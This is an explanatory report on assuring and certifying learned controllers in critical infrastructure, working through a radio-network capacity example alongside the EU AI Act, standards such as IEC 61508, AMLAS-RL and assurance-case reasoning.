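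|---|---|---|
| Allocator | At least 75 units are on, and emergency calls need at most 30 | 30 units for emergency calls, 15 for telemetry and at least 30 for public data |
| Energy controller | Low use means low demand | At least 50 units are on |

The check fails for two reasons. The allocator needs 75 units, but the energy controller guarantees only 50. The energy controller also treats low use as low demand, but use may be low because the allocator is holding traffic back. An engineer can find both problems on paper, without knowing how long a lull must last to cause a collapse.

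In the repaired contracts, the energy controller guarantees 75 units, and the allocator reports how many units it needs, including the emergency reserve and any traffic it is holding back. During the lull, the allocator reports 80, so the energy controller switches off 20 units. When public demand recovers, the allocator reports 100, and full capacity returns after the three-interval restart. Until then, public data has 35 units, which is above its minimum. A surge that needs 60 emergency units would still break the allocator's assumption, so the operator needs a separate rule for surges.

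Each repaired contract relies on the other, but the argument is not circular because it moves forward in time, like the proof of an invariant. All 100 units are on at the start, so the allocator can meet its guarantee in the first interval. The allocator's report then lets the energy controller keep enough units on for the second interval, and so on.

A contract check would also have found the conflict in Sinha and colleagues' test. Their first app never gave a service more than 39% of capacity, so no service could accommodate a phone guaranteed 40%. The test also showed that a contract has to describe how the equipment actually behaves, because the base station treated each service's maximum share as a weight instead of a strict limit. In one 150-cycle period, services exceeded their maximum shares 39% of the time.

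Learned behaviour makes both the assumptions and the guarantees in a contract hard to write. Verification tools can often prove a guarantee only for small neural networks. A safety filter can keep 75 units on, but it can't guarantee a limit on delay, which now also depends on the other controller.

The assumptions are even harder, because no engineer chose them. An allocator trained only with all 100 units on may depend on their all being on without anyone knowing. It may also have learned to rely on the behavior of an energy controller that the operator later replaces. Retraining either controller can create new dependencies, so a change to one is a reason to recheck both contracts.

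Observing each controller separately doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026), Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues recorded an energy-saving app and a data-rate app separately, then predicted their joint effect by giving more weight to the app that acted more often. If the energy app acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The method predicted data rates well, but with these intervals its prediction of how often capacity would be at or below a given level was off by up to 45 percentage points. The energy app kept enough capacity for users and moved in small steps, so with both apps running, it rarely reached the low levels seen when it ran alone. Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall further when apps react strongly to each other, as they do in the example network.

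An operator has to test learned controllers together, under lulls and surges of different lengths, and monitor whether the contracts' assumptions hold during operation. If an assumption fails, replacing only one controller may not help. A fallback allocator that orders 40 emergency units can't restore public data while half the network is off, so the fallback plan should also switch all the equipment back on.

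## Who certifies, and against what

After engineers finish their tests and proofs, someone must decide whether the evidence is good enough. In a self-declaration, the maker examines its own product and signs a statement that it meets the requirements. In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines the product or the maker's working methods. A public authority must approve some systems, such as aircraft, before anyone may use them.

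| Setting | Who decides | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure AI that the EU classes as high-risk | The maker | The AI Act |
| AI in products that need outside assessment under EU product law | An outside body | Product law and the AI Act |
| The US power grid | Nobody before use; regulators can penalise the operator afterwards | Reliability standards |
| Electronic safety systems in industry | An assessor, who must be more independent where the risk is higher | IEC 61508 |
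| Nuclear power stations and civil aircraft | A regulator | Licence conditions or airworthiness rules |

An outside assessment is useful only if it measures the right thing. TM Forum's audits of level 4 networks measure how much of the work the software does, so an audited network could still drop emergency calls.

### When a controller is a "safety component"

Point 2 of Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers infrastructure, applies only to AI systems intended as safety components. Article 3 defines these as components that fulfil a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, treats these criteria as alternatives, so software with no safety purpose can qualify if its failure creates such a danger.

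Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is narrower. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure's physical integrity, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the term further. Under the draft, an infrastructure system qualifies only if it directly protects physical integrity, for example by detecting danger, preventing or limiting damage, or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs, organises or optimises does not qualify. The table gives some of the draft's examples, including two for electricity taken from the summary in law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing, *Critical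 Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Optimising a network or predicting its load |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Water | Pressure sensing in a monitoring system | No example |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in order to monitor grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting demand, where other systems handle safety |

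Suppose the example network's controller gives emergency calls too little capacity after an accident, and callers can't reach an ambulance. The controller seems to qualify under the Act's definition because its failure endangers people. In an example that supports this reading, the Commission's draft classifies a traffic-light controller as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct emergency services.

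The recital and most of the draft support the opposite conclusion. The network can't carry traffic until something divides its capacity, so it needs the controller in a way that it doesn't need a fire alarm. A blocked call also doesn't damage the masts or cables. Besides network optimisation, the draft excludes software that forecasts imbalances on a power grid. The European Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the software and potential harm. The link between a blocked emergency call and harm is arguably just as indirect, since the accident causes the injury.

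The controller is therefore probably a safety component under the Act's definition, but probably not under the draft. The definition carries more legal weight. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft may also change, since it was open for consultation until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A supplier in doubt would be wise to prepare the documents for a high-risk system, because it can't easily reconstruct its training data and design decisions years later.

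A controller that only saves energy is easier to exclude if it can't take capacity away from emergency calls. The energy controller in the earlier collapse could, because it left 50 units on when an accident might have needed 60. Calling it an optimiser would exclude it under the draft, but it would still meet the second part of the Act's definition. If a filter always kept enough equipment on, the controller would be excluded under both. Suppliers also can't avoid classification by splitting one controller into modules, because the draft treats AI systems that serve a listed purpose together as a single system.

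A good filter may also take the main controller out of the high-risk category, since under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The filter itself probably isn't an AI system, because the Act isn't meant to cover rules written entirely by people. A design with a hand-written filter and fallback could therefore fall entirely outside the AI rules. This is reasonable if the filter and fallback prevent the harm, but the 20-unit floor alone doesn't keep delay within its limit in a disaster.

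Classification also depends on the operator. Under the draft, the listing covers only organisations that an EU country has identified as critical entities under the directive on their resilience, so the same software could be high-risk in one company's network and not in another's. Having a person approve each action doesn't change the classification. Annex III separately lists software that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching help. The example network's controller handles emergency calls only as a group, but a version that chose which callers to serve first would come close to that listing.

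### The maker's own assessment

Annex VI sets out the internal control procedure that Article 43(2) prescribes for high-risk infrastructure systems. The provider has to verify that:

1. its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, complies with the Act;
2. the technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
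3. the design process and the plan for monitoring match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. If the operator of the example network built its own controller, it would decide for itself whether 21 days of tests were enough.

The practical case for this arrangement is that the operator knows its network better than an outside body would, and that few assessors have experience with learned controllers. But the engineers who assumed that at most 30 units of emergency traffic arrive per interval would also judge whether that assumption was sound. The Act allows the Commission to introduce outside assessment for these systems later.

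Harmonised standards are meant to make the self-assessment more specific. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

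The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applies as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 supports only the first of the three checks, so a company could follow it fully and still train a controller on too little emergency traffic.

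Standards for the technical requirements were less advanced. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, sent a draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026. A draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached the same stage that month. Its publication was planned for January 2027, which would leave less than eleven months for the Commission to review the standard and for companies to apply it before the duties begin on 2 December 2027.

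To save time, CEN and CENELEC allowed their committee to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), any comments will be addressed in the next version. A first edition could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

### The United States

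The United States has no comparable procedure for AI in infrastructure. NIST, the federal standards institute, plans a profile that would apply its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, describes what the profile should contain. The profile would help operators choose risk-management practices and state their requirements to suppliers. It would also cover testing, resistance to attack, deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually under stress.

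Several of the note's examples resemble methods for the example network. One is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully and alerts its supervisors, like a fallback with an alarm. Another is a plant monitor that watches for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity", or operating envelope. The requirement for deterministic behaviour is less useful than it sounds, because a frozen neural network can always give the same output for the same readings and still jump from 3 units to 29 when one reading changes slightly, as CMARS did.

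The note sets no test, threshold or publication date. NIST's framework is voluntary, so the profile would bind an operator only if a contract or another rule required it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) offers US grid operators a self-assessment of their readiness for AI, based mainly on how well their abilities match their business needs. An operator that is ready in this sense is more likely to make good decisions about controllers, but its readiness is little evidence that a particular controller is safe.

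The grid has binding reliability standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces. The duties fall on the company, whether a person or a program chose the action, but a legal briefing from Mondaq (2026) treats as an open question whether violations caused by AI would carry the same enforcement risk as those caused by people. Unintentional violations can also lead to penalties. Regulators consider a company's compliance history, whether it reported the violation itself and whether it had a compliance programme, so a record of how the company tested and approved its controller could help.

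NERC's cybersecurity standards also require companies to manage changes to systems that can reach important grid equipment. The briefing warns that this may be difficult when AI models change often. A controller retrained every night produces 365 versions a year to account for, compared with four if it is retrained every three months.

By August 2026, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations. According to Mondaq, only Arizona had opened a formal examination. Its commission asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October.

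AAIGF-E is a framework of 111 controls in 11 domains for the electricity sector. Rana's *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure* describes how the framework maps these controls to NERC's cybersecurity standards, NIST's framework and several international standards. A companion paper of May 2026 uses it to look for gaps in the NERC standards. An operator can use such a list to find topics it has no procedure for, but an auditor who ticks all 111 controls still hasn't shown that the controller keeps the grid stable. The framework is an author's proposal, and no US grid operator is obliged to use it.

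### Functional safety standards

Functional safety standards cover equipment that must work correctly to keep a hazard under control, such as an emergency shutdown system. The basic standard, IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment in continuous use, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows less than one in 100 million hours.

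Testing alone can hardly show that software meets even level 1, because by the formula for failure-free tests it would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. The standard therefore relies on how engineers develop the software, including how they write requirements, review the design and test the code. These methods suit code that people write, but not the parameters of a neural network.

The 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, which it doesn't recommend at levels 2 to 4. This entry is narrower than a ban on neural networks, though people sometimes read it as one. Still, an engineer who wants to use a learned controller for a safety function will find no suitable method in the standard.

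ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, tries to connect the two fields. It places AI technology in one of three classes:

- Class I: existing functional safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are insufficient, but additional methods can make up for this.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

The report also grades how the AI affects safety. If the example network's controller were the only protection for emergency calls, it would perform the safety function itself, which is the most demanding case. With a filter and a fallback in place, it would affect safety only indirectly, through how often they have to act. A small, frozen neural network that verification tools can analyse might fall into Class II, while a large one that learns every few minutes would probably fall into Class III.

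The technical report contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing requirements, guidance and worked examples in the TS 22440 series, and IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. A contract that refers to these standards should therefore name the edition, or the supplier and the operator may test against different texts.

### Nuclear and aviation regulators

Nuclear regulators start from the licence for the whole plant. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission classifies AI by whether it gives people insight, collaborates with them, operates under their supervision, or acts without their intervention. The commission expects regulatory scrutiny to increase with autonomy. In 2024, the US, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles that build on existing nuclear engineering practice and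 account for both autonomy and the consequences of failure.

A US nuclear plant may change its equipment without the regulator's prior approval only if the change meets a set of criteria. One is that the change must not increase the frequency of accidents more than minimally. For a retrained neural network, the plant would have to estimate that increase, but testing can't measure very low failure rates. A learned controller is much easier to justify where its failure can't affect a safety system, for example in scheduling maintenance.

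The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which continues to change. The agency intends to handle them separately because methods for approving a fixed design don't suit one that changes itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction and opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025.

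Aircraft and reactors are built in many similar copies, so one approval can cover years of use. Each radio network is unique and changes whenever someone builds a tower block, so copying aviation's full approval process would be expensive for a network operator. The rule against using unapproved versions is much cheaper to adopt, and the release gate for retrained controllers already includes it.

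### AMLAS-RL

Most of these rules specify who must be satisfied, but not how to build the argument for a controller trained by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) proposes AMLAS-RL, which adapts an earlier method designed for supervised learning. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a written argument, and a failure can send engineers back to an earlier stage. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

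| Stage | Evidence | In the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the controller, based on the whole system and its surroundings | Arrive in at least 60% of missions; at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones; collide in at most 10% of missions |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that developers can build and test | Unchanged, because the controller alone steers the vehicle |
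| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; plans for training, internal tests and verification | 500 training runs, 1,000 internal trials and a separate plan from the verification team |
| 4. Model learning | The trained controller, a log of design choices including the reward, and test results | 60.2% arrived; 15.94 steps in unsafe zones on average; 7.56% collided |
| 5. Model verification | Results from the verification team | Met the requirements in 500 random trials, but not in 250 that began near the obstacle |
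| 6. Model deployment | Integration tests and a log of the events that led to errors | Not reached |

The largest change from the earlier method is in the third stage. Reinforcement learning creates its data during training, usually in a simulator, so engineers can't inspect a set of examples at the start as they can in supervised learning. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the usual data requirements to the simulator and the training plan. For the example network, simulated readings would have to resemble those of the real counters (relevance), and delay would have to respond to capacity as it does in reality (accuracy). Training would also have to include enough surges among the quiet intervals (balance), as well as disasters and equipment faults (completeness).

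Developers don't see the verification plan while they build the controller, so they can't tune it to the plan's tests. This separation proved useful in the demonstration. When the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, 57.6% of missions succeeded and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage instead of deploying the controller.

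The evidence for the earlier passes is weaker than it looks. A controller with a true success rate of 58% would score 60.2% or better in about 8% of such tests. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results give only an average. A vehicle that spent no steps there in half its missions and 32 in the other half would average 16 and break the limit half the time.

### An assurance case for the example network

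An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Consider the example network before the hospital opens, with one learned controller, a filter and a fallback that gives emergency calls 40 units. The top claim is that this combination is acceptable for dividing the network's capacity among its three services. The operator could support it with five sub-claims:

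| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The goals cover what users need | Control-room staff reviewed invented days that met the goals; the operator added minimums for telemetry and public data, and counted refused calls as misses | A need that nobody mentioned, such as video from ambulances |
| Emergency calls always have at least 20 units | A proof of the filter, and regular tests with a proposal of 19 units | A way for commands to reach the equipment without passing the filter |
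| Emergency-call delay stays under 50 ms in 99.9% of intervals | 2,995 ten-minute blocks of trial operation without a failure, and a proof that limits the backlog | More than 30 units of emergency traffic arriving per interval |
| The fallback can take over safely | Tests that start from states the learned controller left behind | More than 30 units arriving, or rain that reduces what each unit carries |
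| Staff notice when the evidence no longer applies | Tests of the alarms for missed intervals, unfamiliar readings and altered files | A faulty counter that reports ordinary values |

The sub-claims need an argument that joins them, namely that the combination is acceptable if the goals are right, the controller and filter meet them in tested conditions, the fallback covers failures, and staff notice when conditions change. A reviewer can challenge this argument as well as the evidence. For example, it depends on staff noticing a change early enough for the fallback to help, but the alarm for missed intervals is too slow for a sudden surge.

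The weakest point is the assumption that at most 30 units of emergency traffic arrive per interval. The backlog proof and the fallback both depend on it, and only past records and a judgement about the next disaster support it.

Suppose, as a rough example, that the engineers are 90% confident in the 30-unit maximum, and that the case fails if the maximum is wrong. If it is right, they are 99% confident in each of the five sub-claims. Their confidence in the whole case is then between 85.5% and 89.1%, depending on whether the sub-claims tend to fail separately or together. Further tests that raise the 99% to 99.9% would change the range to between 89.6% and 89.9%, but no work on the sub-claims can raise it above 90%.

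These percentages are only judgements, so the calculation is better for finding the weakest link than for deciding whether to approve the controller. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that published methods for such calculations can give implausible results.

The operator can strengthen the case by designing for 40 arriving units, which requires a larger fallback and probably more energy. It could also write the 30-unit maximum into the top claim, which would make the claim easier to support but wouldn't help callers in a larger disaster.

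### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson (2011) raises this objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and argues that safety engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe. One example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

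The same thing could easily happen with the example network. An engineer asked to show that at most 30 units arrive per interval will search the traffic records, find no interval with more than 28, and stop. If asked instead how 40 units could arrive, the engineer might call the planning office and learn about the hospital.

One reply is to build this second question into the case. In eliminative argumentation, a method that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list reasons each claim might be false and gain confidence only as they rule those reasons out. The last column of the table above starts such a list. But the people who write the list can still leave out doubts they would rather not investigate.

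Another reply is to have somebody else challenge the case, as the separate verification team does in AMLAS-RL. Even that method's own demonstration has problems that a critical reader could catch. It reports a collision rate of 7.56% from 1,000 trials, which is impossible because it would mean 75.6 collisions. The formulas for the model checker also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a crash in at least 60% of missions. The published results follow the intended meaning, so the swap is probably a mistake in the text, but the same mistake in a real verification tool could lead to a dangerous controller being approved.

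Defenders also point out that the alternatives are open to the same bias. A company that fills in a checklist can persuade itself just as easily that its system is safe, and a checklist doesn't show why the evidence is supposed to be sufficient. After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

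The objection therefore counts more against letting a project team judge its own case than against writing a case at all. A written argument gives a critic a specific claim to challenge, such as the 30-unit maximum, but this helps only if the critic is independent and has enough time and authority to delay the release. The EU's internal control procedure doesn't require an outside reviewer, so an operator that wants one has to appoint one itself.
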